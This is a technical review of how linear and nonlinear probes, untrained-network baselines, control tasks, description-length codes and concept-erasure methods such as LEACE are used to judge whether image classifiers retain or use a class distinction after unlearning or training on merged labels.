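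Yong and colleagues started both the original and the retrained CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-100. That dataset has no airplane class, so the pretraining did not teach the networks that class directly. But it provided features from 100 other classes, including rockets, trains and buses, which makes the low score of 45.1% more surprising. The shared starting weights may also explain part of the high CKA between the networks' earlier layers. Yong and colleagues also used pretrained weights for TinyImageNet, but all their probe results come from CIFAR-10.

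The original Swin-T networks of Dehghani and colleagues averaged about 83% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 86% on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet is much harder, so this order would be very unusual if the networks had started from random weights. Pretraining on ImageNet would explain it, but the networks would then have already seen images of every TinyImageNet class, because all of those classes come from ImageNet.

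The probe scores are also what one would expect if the Swin-T networks' pretraining had included the left-out class. On the networks supposedly trained without the class, probes scored between 82% and 96% on ten TinyImageNet classes, with an average of 88.2%. The original networks' output averaged 87.8% on the same classes, so leaving the class out made no visible difference. These scores should not count as evidence about unseen classes unless the starting weights are known to come from training without those classes. The ResNet-18 averages, about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100, don't raise this concern because that architecture can reach them from random weights.

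### Classes learned and then suppressed

An unlearned network has a different history from the retrained reference. It learned the class along with all the others, and a later procedure then stopped it from giving that answer. Four of the methods that Yong and colleagues tested brought output accuracy on airplanes down to 0.02% or less while a probe still found most of the airplanes:

- SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the class, left a probe score of 70.2%.
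- POUR-D, one of two methods based on neural collapse, also left 70.2%.
- Amnesiac left 74.7%.
- POUR-P, which projects the penultimate layer and leaves all earlier layers unchanged, left 83.4%.

These scores are 25 to 38 points above the retrained reference's 45.1%. Some of that gap may arise because the unlearned networks had trained on the airplane photographs used for scoring, while the retrained network had not. A network often represents photographs from its training set more distinctly than new ones. Fitting the probe only briefly would widen the gap further, because a probe quickly learns a suppressed class that still forms a compact group.

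Dehghani and colleagues' results on test photographs avoid the problem of familiar images, because the networks were not trained on those photographs. The table gives averages over ten suppressed classes on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, all with ResNet-18. The last column shows how well each network's own head classified the kept classes of CIFAR-100, averaged over networks with different classes removed.

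| Network | Probe on the missing class, CIFAR-10 | Probe on the missing class, CIFAR-100 | Output on kept classes, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 79.9% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Finetune | 92.6% | 82.7% | 79.1% |
| DELETE | 95.6% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Bad Teacher | 92.4% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 81.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| SCRUB | 91.6% | 72.1% | 71.1% |

Finetune continues training on the kept classes. DELETE is a form of distillation. Negative Gradient+ raises the loss on the unwanted class while lowering it on the others, and SCRUB pushes the network's outputs for that class away from those of the original network.

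On CIFAR-10, all ten methods that Dehghani and colleagues tested left the suppressed class easier to recover, on average, than a class the network had never seen. The advantage ranged from 2 to 16 points, much less than Yong and colleagues found. SCRUB's probe score for airplanes was 46.0% in the earlier study, almost the same as for the retrained reference, but 92.7% in the later one, compared with 80.1% for the reference. Each group used its own settings for SCRUB, so the probe may not be the only reason the results differ.

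The result largely reverses on CIFAR-100. For seven of the ten methods, the probe scored seven to nine points lower on the suppressed class than on a class the network had never seen. DELETE scored about the same as this reference, and only Finetune and one other method scored higher. General damage to the network may explain some of the lower scores, since SCRUB also lowered the network's score on the kept classes by about nine points. But Bad Teacher hardly affected the kept classes, and its probe score still fell to 73.0%.

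A class that a network has learned is thus not always easier to recover than one it has never seen. Suppression can scatter photographs of the class in feature space or push them towards other classes, whereas in a retrained network their positions depend on the features learned for the other classes. A probe score well below the retrained reference, like one well above it, therefore shows that the network differs from one that never saw the class, and does not prove thorough removal.

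The two networks also have to be compared on the same class. Dehghani and colleagues do this for their own measure of recovery, and it works for probes too. In the network trained without airplanes, a probe recognised 80.1% of them. It recognised 95.7% after DELETE, 15.6 points more, and 83.3% after Negative Gradient+, only 3.2 points more. Nearly all of the Negative Gradient+ score can therefore arise without any training on airplanes.

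### Missing images, present labels

In a retrained reference, the dropped class is absent from both the photographs and the labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) removed only the images. They trained a teacher on all ten handwritten digits, then trained a student on the teacher's graded probabilities, with every 3 removed from the student's training images. The student's targets still included the class 3, because the teacher gave some 8s and 5s a small probability of being a 3.

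The student made 133 errors on the 1,010 test images of a 3, an accuracy of 87%. Most of these errors arose because the constant for the digit 3 in its head was too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised that constant alone by 3.5, the errors on 3s fell to 14, an accuracy of 98.6%. They chose the increase that gave the best overall result on the test set, which slightly inflates this figure. The airplane probe of Yong and colleagues, which rarely gave its label, may have had a similar fault.

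The student's success is weak evidence about whether the distinction would survive without labels, because the student was trained to match targets that encoded how much an 8 or a 5 resembled a 3. The retrained networks in unlearning studies did not receive this information.

In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) separated the two stages by introducing the hints only after training the hidden layers. Each image showed a circle, rectangle or triangle in red, blue, green or yellow, giving 12 combinations. A small convolutional network learned ten of them as separate classes, and nothing in the labels showed that "red-circle" and "red-triangle" share a colour. The network correctly classified more than 99% of new images of those ten combinations, but none of the images of the two left out.

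Abramov then froze the network and fitted a new linear layer to its 64 hidden values. The images again came only from the ten trained combinations, but the labels were now graded by how much the class names overlapped:

S(a, b) = letters in the words that a and b share / letters in all their distinct words

For "red-circle" and "red-triangle" this gives 3/17, or 0.18. Each image gets a value of 1 for its true class and S for every other class, and the values are then scaled to sum to one. A red triangle's label therefore puts about 35% on "red-triangle", 6% on "red-circle" and 17% on "yellow-triangle", even if those last two classes never appear in an image.

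The new layer learns to raise its "red-circle" score for red shapes and for circles of any colour. If the hidden values represent colour and shape separately, a red circle raises the score on both counts and so gets the highest score. This test is stricter than an ordinary probe in one respect, because the new layer is trained on no images of the missing class. The objection about labelled examples therefore doesn't apply in its usual form, although the class names still indicate which classes are related.

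When red circles and yellow triangles were left out, the new layer identified them correctly in 77.3% of cases on average. When green circles and blue triangles were left out, the average was 41.2%, with 74.3% for green circles and 10.4% for blue triangles. The latter is barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 classes. Training the whole network on graded labels from the start didn't help with blue triangles either (0.2%), so Abramov attributes the difficulty to the hidden layer rather than the new linear layer.

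Missing combinations should be among the easiest dropped classes to recover. To separate the ten trained classes, the network had to distinguish red from blue and circles from triangles, so training rewarded every feature that a red circle requires. Training on birds, ships and seven other classes may not reward every feature that an airplane requires. Recovery of blue triangles still nearly failed, which suggests that networks do not automatically learn separate features for each part of a combination.

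In a further experiment, Abramov added copies of training images with wrong but related labels, such as a red triangle labelled "red-rectangle", and trained the network for 200 epochs instead of 50. The averages rose to 91.1% and 61.4%, and the figure for blue triangles rose from 10.4% to 37.6%. Related labels helped more than the same number of randomly chosen wrong labels, which gave averages of 61.3% and 43.4%. But the figure for blue triangles also rose with random labels, to 29.5%, so much of the gain for that class may come from longer training or from label noise of any kind.

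## Controls for what the probe and an untrained network contribute

A probe can often tell airplanes from dogs using the activations of a network with random weights, because random filters still respond to edges and colours. Some of the probe's accuracy also comes from its own training, which uses labels that the network never had. High probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training on merged labels created or preserved the distinction.

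### Decoding before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen compared trained and untrained networks. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-50 on sets of 3,430 images for their shape, texture and colour tasks. For each layer and attribute, they tried linear decoders with 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

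Before training, linear decoders already identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50, while shape was harder and texture hardest. In the letter images, they identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 4.3% by chance. Accuracy was lower in AlexNet's later layers and only about 25% in ResNet-50. An untrained baseline therefore has to come from the same layer of the same architecture as the trained network being probed.

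Training made the labelled attribute easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other attributes became harder to decode but stayed above chance, so a probe can score above chance even when training has suppressed the distinction. Hermann and Lampinen plot the trained networks' scores but don't list them, so readers can only estimate the size of the drop.

Two details of the design could affect that size. AlexNet's fully connected layers were narrowed to 29 units for the shape, texture and colour tasks, which limits how much they can encode about attributes the head doesn't use. But suppression also occurred in ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer is much wider. Images were also normalised for trained networks but not for untrained ones, so the two sets of decoders received inputs on different scales.

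When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the network favoured colour, and in two AlexNet layers shape became harder to decode than before training. A network can therefore suppress even a useful feature if an easier one predicts the label equally well. In another test, one attribute determined the label and a second matched the label only part of the time. The network generally suppressed the second attribute by about the same amount at match rates below 90%, but at 90% the attribute became slightly easier to decode.

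Probes may recover the distinction between merged classes better than they recover these attributes, because training can strengthen features that also separate the merged classes. For example, fur helps a network place a dog under "airplane or dog" instead of "bird or horse", and it also distinguishes dogs from airplanes.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* that training can improve the decoding of a property absent from the labels. They tested 12 architectures on images of 1 to 30 black and white dots, comparing networks trained on ImageNet labels with untrained ones. One linear classifier predicted the exact number of dots (chance 3.3%), and another predicted which of two images had more dots (chance 50%). The table shows five of the architectures.

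| Architecture | Exact number, untrained | Exact number, trained | More dots, untrained | More dots, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.4% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.6% | 27.6% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.8% | 29.6% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.9% | 31.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 3.4% | 29.8% | 58.9% | 96.0% |

Training on ImageNet raised accuracy on the exact number in all 12 architectures, but training AlexNet on shuffled ImageNet labels reduced it from 21.4% to 4.9%. Training can therefore raise or lower accuracy on an unlabelled property, depending on what the network must learn in order to predict the labels.

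The table also shows that an untrained baseline can be too low. The untrained ViT-B/16 did better than the untrained AlexNet at picking the larger number but far worse at naming the exact number. Cho and colleagues trained the exact-number classifiers with a learning rate of 0.00001 for at most 200 passes, or about 22,500 steps. Over that many steps, a weight can move by only about 0.2 in total, which may be too little if an untrained network's hidden values barely differ between images. If so, much of the apparent gain from training ViT-B/16 could be a gain in how quickly the classifier learns.

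Harder test images can reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks that barely shows on easier ones. Cho and colleagues tested whether AlexNet could identify which of two images had the higher proportion of white dots. When that image also had more white dots, the untrained network scored 76.9% and the trained one 78.9%. When it had fewer, the scores were 49.9% and 60.6%. If the training labels merged dogs and airplanes, a similar test would use dogs photographed against the sky and airplanes parked on grass, because a probe that relies on background colour would fail on them.

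Training sometimes adds almost nothing that a probe can detect. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network that builds molecules step by step. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could generate good molecules. The paper concludes that such probes are insensitive to what training achieved.

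### Scoring a probe between two references

A simple score can place the merged-label network between an untrained network and the full-label reference. It is offered here as an illustration, not as an established measure:

S = (A_merged − A_untrained) / (A_full − A_untrained)

Each A is the held-out accuracy of a two-way probe for airplanes and dogs, fitted to the same layer of the same architecture. A score of 1 means that the probe is as accurate on a network trained with merged labels as on one trained with full labels, and 0 means that it is only as accurate as on an untrained network. The numbers in the table are invented.

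| Untrained | Merged labels | Full labels | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 98% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 70% | 98% | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 98% | −0.29 |
| 94% | 95% | 96% | 0.50 |

The negative score matches what Hermann and Lampinen found for attributes outside the label. The probe's accuracy is still above the 50% expected by chance, but it was higher on the untrained network.

The last row is unreliable because the two references are so close. With 2,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which alone moves S by about 0.25 in either direction. Such a score would mean little without several training runs and several random starts.

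A ten-way probe would give a misleading S, because training on merged labels also helps the probe find the right pair. Suppose the probe scores 40% on the untrained network and 95% on the full-label reference. If training on merged labels lets it find the right pair for 95% of images but leaves airplanes and dogs completely mixed, it scores 47.5% and S is 0.14.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar pair of references for a different task. It trains decoders to reconstruct a layer's input from its output, and compares the pretrained layer with a random one and with one trained jointly with the decoder. The jointly trained layer roughly indicates how well the decoder could do under favourable conditions, much as the full-label reference does for a probe.

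### How many labels a linear rule can fit

An untrained network doesn't reveal how much a probe could achieve by memorising its training labels. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the limit for linear rules. Take p points in n dimensions in general position, which here means that no n of them lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension through the origin. The number of ways to divide them into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin is

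C(p, n) = 2 Σₖ (p − 1 choose k), with k from 0 to n − 1

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given division can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the old division yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one less degree of freedom, so the number of divisions that double is C(p, n − 1). This gives

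C(p + 1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n − 1)

There are 2ᵖ possible labellings of p points, so a random one is separable with probability C(p, n)/2ᵖ. That probability is 1 when p is at most n and one half when p = 2n. With 512 features, half of all labellings of 1,024 points are separable. The probe's added constant acts as one more dimension, which raises the number of points to 1,026.

The share of random labellings that a linear rule can fit drops sharply as the number of points grows. With 512 features, the share is roughly 99% or more for 950 points but only about 1% for 1,100. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, notes that this drop approaches a step as the number of dimensions grows.

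Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training photographs is therefore no evidence that the layer separates airplanes from dogs. With all 10,000 training photographs of the two classes, a linear rule has essentially no chance of fitting random labels perfectly, but a least-squares fit would still get roughly 59% of them right. The same fit would score 50% on held-out photographs with random labels, so only held-out accuracy is evidence that the layer separates the classes.

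Wider layers make the problem worse. The AlexNet layer that Cho and colleagues decoded has 43,264 values per image, and they fitted their decoders to 14,400 images. If the activations for those images are in general position, a linear rule could fit any labelling of them.

A linear probe has more difficulty fitting random labels when the hidden values lie close to a few points or in a low-dimensional subspace. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. If neural collapse gave two photographs exactly the same hidden values, no probe could label them differently. Real collapse leaves small differences that a linear probe can in principle still use.

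### Control tasks for a merged pair

A second task with random answers can measure how much a probe can learn without help from the structure of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this method for language models. The main task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from hidden values. The control task assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict the tag for a new occurrence only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

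They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise the random one much better. Smaller hidden layers, stronger weight decay and fewer training examples could all improve selectivity, but dropout did not reliably do so.

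Photographs have no direct counterpart to a repeated word, so their control labels have to follow something else that recurs in both the training and test sets. If each airplane and dog photograph received its own random label, the training photographs would contain no information about the test labels, and every probe would score about 50%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds control labels to test for a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning leads to the right answer. Early states lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each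 position but removes any finer pattern.

For airplanes and dogs, background colour is an obvious shortcut. A researcher could sort the photographs into 20 groups by average colour and then fit two control probes:

- **Random group labels.** Every group gets one random label. The score measures how well the probe can read colour from the layer and memorise an arbitrary rule about it.
- **Shuffled class labels.** The true labels change places within each group. If 90% of the photographs in a blue group show airplanes, a probe can still be right 90% of the time there by using colour alone.

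Suppose the ordinary probe scores 92% and the probe on shuffled class labels scores 70%. The layer then supports 22 points of accuracy that these colour groups can't explain. Those points could still come from another shortcut, such as object size.

Critics have questioned what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, so the task is a poor match for a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it was the worst probe, but other evidence in the same paper suggested otherwise.

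A high score on a random control task can reflect the layer as well as the power of the probe, because the hidden values may themselves help with the task. Random word labels are easy to learn from a layer that clearly represents word identity, and random colour groups are easy to learn from one that clearly represents colour.

### Description length and learning curves

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that takes this into account. It counts the bits needed to send all the labels to a receiver who has only the hidden values, including the bits needed to convey the probe itself.

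Their online code needs only an ordinary probe. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂K bits each for K classes. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden values)

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident error costs many bits.

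In an invented example with 10,000 photographs of airplanes and dogs, sending the labels without a probe takes 10,000 bits. Probes on the untrained network and on the network trained with merged labels end with the same loss per photograph but learn at different speeds.

| Photographs in the block | Bits per photograph, untrained | Bits per photograph, merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
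| 101–1,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total bits | 4,160 | 3,000 |

If the final accuracies are also equal, the accuracy-based score S is zero. Description lengths can replace the accuracies in the formula, with the signs reversed because shorter is better. If the full-label reference needs 1,500 bits, S becomes (4,160 − 3,000)/(4,160 − 1,500), or 0.44, because merged training has made the distinction easier to learn without raising the final accuracy.

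Voita and Titov found differences of this kind in ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang had studied. At the first layer above the word embeddings, a probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.8% on the trained model and 95.7% on a randomised one, but the online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained model and 294,000 for the randomised one. The randomised model kept its trained word embeddings, so training also contributed to its high accuracy. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the control task was about 75% longer.

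They also tested a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. However, in earlier work on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a variational code compressed much less well than an online one, so the online code seems safer for images.

A learning curve gives much the same information in a more familiar form. It plots the probe's held-out accuracy after fitting to, say, 4, 20, 200 and 10,000 labelled photographs of the pair. Two hypothetical layers illustrate why the curve helps. In both, the means of airplanes and dogs lie six noise standard deviations apart, so the best linear rule is right 99.87% of the time. The noise fills all 512 directions in one layer but only five in the other.

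With two labelled photographs per class, a simple probe can average each pair and assign new photographs to the nearer average. It scores about 75% in the layer with noise in all directions and 99% in the layer with noise in five. With 100 photographs per class, both scores exceed 99%, so a comparison at that size alone would not show that four labels are almost enough in the layer with noise in five directions.

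Learning curves also help test the objection that the probe learns the distinction from its own labels. A probe that succeeds with four labelled photographs can't have learned much about airplanes from them, but one that needs thousands may have learned much more from its labels.

### When a low score is misleading

All these controls guard against overestimating the network, but a weak probe leads to underestimating it. The probe's training may stop too soon, which may explain the 45.1% that Yong and colleagues reported for unseen airplanes. Trying many learning rates and weight decays, as Hermann and Lampinen did, reduces this risk, provided that the same search is done for the probe on the untrained network.

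Features on very different scales can cause the same failure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, define a measure that makes this precise. Given points of class A and class B, consider every flat boundary that has all of A on one side:

s(A, B) = 1 − (smallest number of B points on A's side) / (number of A points)

An s of 1 means that a boundary separates the classes completely. If the best boundary around 5,000 dogs also encloses 50 airplanes, s is 0.99.

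They proved that an affine map cannot change s if it keeps distinct points distinct. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is such a map, as long as no coordinate is constant. If rescaling turns a failed probe into a successful one, the information was already linearly available and the fitting procedure failed to find it. This can happen when the gap between the classes and the noise within them shrink together.

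In practice, Wei and colleagues search for good boundaries and can only put a lower limit on s, because a separating boundary may exist even if the search doesn't find it. By Cover's theorem, s can equal 1 even for completely random labels when there are few points and many dimensions, so a boundary that perfectly separates the training points still has to work on new photographs.

A distinction can also be present in a form that no linear rule can extract. Suppose airplanes form two tight groups at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and dogs form two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The signs of the two coordinates agree for airplanes and differ for dogs. The best straight line gets three of the four groups right, but ordinary logistic regression finds no useful direction and scores 50%. A probe with one small hidden layer could classify every photograph correctly.

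If a nonlinear probe fails, that is therefore stronger evidence that the network has lost the information. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on lists of 32 binary values that contained an easy linear feature and a difficult one, which depended on whether two of the values differed. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time, the networks relied mainly on the easy one. A decoder with 64 hidden units, fitted to 2,048 examples, then recovered the difficult feature only slightly better than a linear decoder did. Yet linear decoders still recovered individual input values with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept some information about those values but had not combined it in a usable form.

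Success with a nonlinear probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may compute the distinction itself from simpler features. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network helps here too. If adding a hidden layer to the probe improves accuracy equally on the trained and untrained networks, the improvement probably comes from the probe.

### Probes built without clean labels

Another way to limit the probe's contribution is to give it no better labels than the network had. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) did this in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. With a probability between 20% and 100%, they replaced each of a network's training labels with one drawn at random from all classes. They trained most networks until the networks fitted nearly all of these labels, including the wrong ones, which typically reduced accuracy on correctly labelled test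 images.

They built three probes from the same corrupted labels:

- **MASC** finds, for each label, the subspace that captures 99% of the variation in the hidden values, and assigns a new image to the subspace with which it makes the smallest angle. Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that its decision rule is quadratic.
- **VeLPIC** reduces each subspace to a single direction and chooses the label whose direction gives the largest projection. It is a linear probe, but it involves no training.
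- **Logistic regression** is the usual linear probe, fitted for 20 epochs at one learning rate.

For most networks, MASC did better than the network's own output in at least one layer. VeLPIC often did better still, especially when many labels were wrong. Logistic regression usually did worse than VeLPIC, although both are linear and used the same labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression is fitted to reproduce the wrong labels, whereas MASC and VeLPIC only summarise the images under each label.

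A calculation for a rule based on class averages shows why summaries can resist such errors. With ten equally common classes and 80% corruption, 28% of the images labelled "dog" are dogs and 8% come from each other class. If the corruption leaves the hidden values unchanged, the average hidden list for that label is

0.2 μ_dog + 0.8 μ_all

where μ_dog is the mean for dogs and μ_all the mean for all images. The second part is the same for every label, so it cancels when a probe compares projections onto these averages. The ranking of the classes is then the same as with perfect labels. Real networks depart from this ideal because training on wrong labels also changes the hidden values.

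Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the head's weights with VeLPIC's directions and set its constants to zero. This raised the network's test accuracy in most cases, with no further training. The last hidden layer and the corrupted labels were therefore enough to produce the better answers. ResNet-18 was an exception, because no probe on its last hidden layer was more accurate than the network's own output.

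MASC did well on ResNet-18's early layers, but when many labels were wrong, it already beat the network's best accuracy before training began. In the earliest layer examined, which has 16,384 values, MASC's accuracy hardly changed during training, so most of its success there seems to come from the architecture and the probe.

In every network, the best trained layer beat the best untrained layer at low levels of label corruption. At 80% corruption, MASC did better on the untrained network in three of the seven combinations of network and dataset, and VeLPIC did so in one. A probe can therefore recover less from a network trained on mostly wrong labels than from one with random weights.

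MASC and VeLPIC can use corrupted labels because those labels still slightly favour the correct class. A coarse label favours neither class in a merged pair, so these probes can't separate the two. Without the original labels, a probe has to find the two groups itself, as in the clustering step of the Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test. Running that test on an untrained ResNet-18 as well would show how much of the grouping comes from training.

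## Tests of whether the network uses the distinction

Suppose a probe on one layer separates dogs from airplanes much better in a network trained on merged labels than in an untrained network. One could still make three different claims about the layer. The distinction is present if the hidden values of dogs and airplanes follow different distributions, so that some rule, however complicated, can tell them apart better than chance. It is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the values is such a rule. The network uses it if changing the distinction, and nothing else in the layer, changes the output.

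A probe tested on held-out photographs can establish the first two claims but not the third, that the network uses the distinction, because the probe's weights aren't part of the network. A network can also use a distinction that isn't linearly readable, because its later hidden layers are nonlinear and can respond to a difference that no weighted sum would reveal.

### Two senses of "linearly represents"

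Researchers use "linearly represents" for both the second claim and the third. In the weak sense, a network linearly represents a feature if an accurate linear probe for it exists at some layer. The strong sense also requires the network to use the probe's direction when it computes something that involves the feature.

A probe is enough to test the weak sense, which also suits some practical questions. For example, a hospital that shares hidden values instead of scans needs to know what information a recipient could extract from them, whether or not the original network used that information.

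The argument for the strong sense is that a useful computation can make other, unused features readable as a by-product. Let a be 1 for a photograph that shows fur and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 for an outdoor scene. No linear rule on a and b can pick out the photographs with exactly one of the two, a combination called exclusive or (XOR). Now add a neuron that responds only to fur outdoors:

c = max(0, a + b − 1)

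The sum a + b − 2c is 1 for photographs with exactly one of the two properties and 0 for all others, so a linear probe can read XOR perfectly even if the rest of the network needs only c. The weak sense also covers a feature that the network doesn't track, as long as the network tracks another feature that always occurs with it in the data.

### Removing the distinction at one layer

To test for use, a researcher has to change the hidden values. For a merged pair the procedure is as follows.

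1. Choose a layer, run training photographs of dogs and airplanes through the network, and store the layer's values.
2. Find the directions that separate the two classes.
3. Remove those directions from the values of held-out photographs. Check that a newly fitted probe now scores about 50%.
4. Pass the altered values through the remaining layers and the original head, with all weights unchanged, and measure accuracy on the five coarse labels.
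5. Repeat the test with random directions, changing each photograph's values by the same amount.

If removing the chosen directions lowers coarse accuracy much more than removing random ones does, the later layers depended on something in the chosen directions. The random control is necessary because almost any large change to a layer can lower accuracy. Matching only the number of directions makes the test too lenient, because the random directions may carry much less variance. In a layer with 512 values, a random direction carries 1/512 of the total variance on average, and a direction that separates two classes may carry far more.

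One way to carry out steps 2 and 3 is iterative null-space projection. It fits a linear classifier, removes the directions its weights use, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always naming the most common class. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs no iteration. Let δ be the difference between the two class means, μ the mean of all stored values and Σ their covariance matrix. For two classes, the edit simplifies to

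h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

where Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ. Afterwards the two class means are equal on the data used for fitting. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why this is enough: when the means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant one, under any convex loss. Among all edits of this general form that equalise the means, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. The result holds for any lists of numbers, so it is not specific to language models or image classifiers.

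A variant called Oracle LEACE uses the true class of each photograph. With equal numbers of dogs and airplanes, and δ pointing from airplanes to dogs, it subtracts δ/2 from every dog and adds δ/2 to every airplane.

At the penultimate layer, LEACE can change the scores only by multiples of Wδ. If Wδ = 0, the edit cannot affect the output, so no experiment is needed.

Null-space projection lacks this property because it removes the probe's weight direction instead of δ. Suppose the head reads only coordinate 1, the classes differ only in coordinate 2, and the same noise affects both. The best probe subtracts coordinate 1 from coordinate 2 to cancel the noise. Projecting out that direction replaces both coordinates with their average. This changes the head's input, even though the class difference had no effect on the head before the projection.

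At earlier layers, only an intervention can show whether the difference matters. Imagine a layer with one coordinate for fur and one for wings, where dogs lie at (1, 0), airplanes at (0, 1) and all other classes at (0, 0). Removing the difference moves dogs and airplanes to (½, ½). The effect depends on how later layers compute the score for "airplane or dog":

| Score computed by later layers | Dogs and airplanes before removal | After removal | Other classes |
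|---|---|---|---|
| fur + wings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, fur − ½) + max(0, wings − ½) | ½ | 0 | 0 |

A probe on this layer would give the same result for both networks, but removal destroys the coarse answer only in the second.

Even there, moving a dog all the way to the airplanes' position at (0, 1) would leave the score at ½. The coarse answer doesn't depend on which class the photograph shows, but the computation fails if the photograph resembles each class only halfway. This could happen in a network that learns separate features for each merged class. Swapping the classes and removing their difference therefore test different kinds of dependence, and a study of merged labels would benefit from both.

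### Removal tests on language models

The best-known removal experiments concern language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used null-space projection to remove linguistic properties from the final layer of BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, and then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, the input included the word itself, so accuracy before removal was about 94%.

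| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered for word prediction. A probe could also easily detect phrase starts, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, although six is a small number for such a test.

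The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the projection removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's final layer, and removing any 738 would leave very little. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the true property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the projection had removed more than the property itself.

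A finding that a property isn't used also applies only to the layer and task tested. Removing phrase-start information from BERT's final layer lowered its accuracy at predicting a hidden word by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. The losses were larger when the information was removed from some of the middle layers.

The result also depends on the erasure method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the test with null-space projection, LEACE, and a simpler method, mean projection. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than null-space projection, which by the original standard means there was no evidence of use. This did not happen with the other two methods. A likely reason is that null-space projection removes many directions, and removing the same number of random directions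 is very destructive. For two merged classes, LEACE removes only one direction.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, using data that made a particular property useless for the task. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe with one hidden layer still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, compared with 82.9% in a network trained on the same number of ordinary sentences. Chance was 50%.

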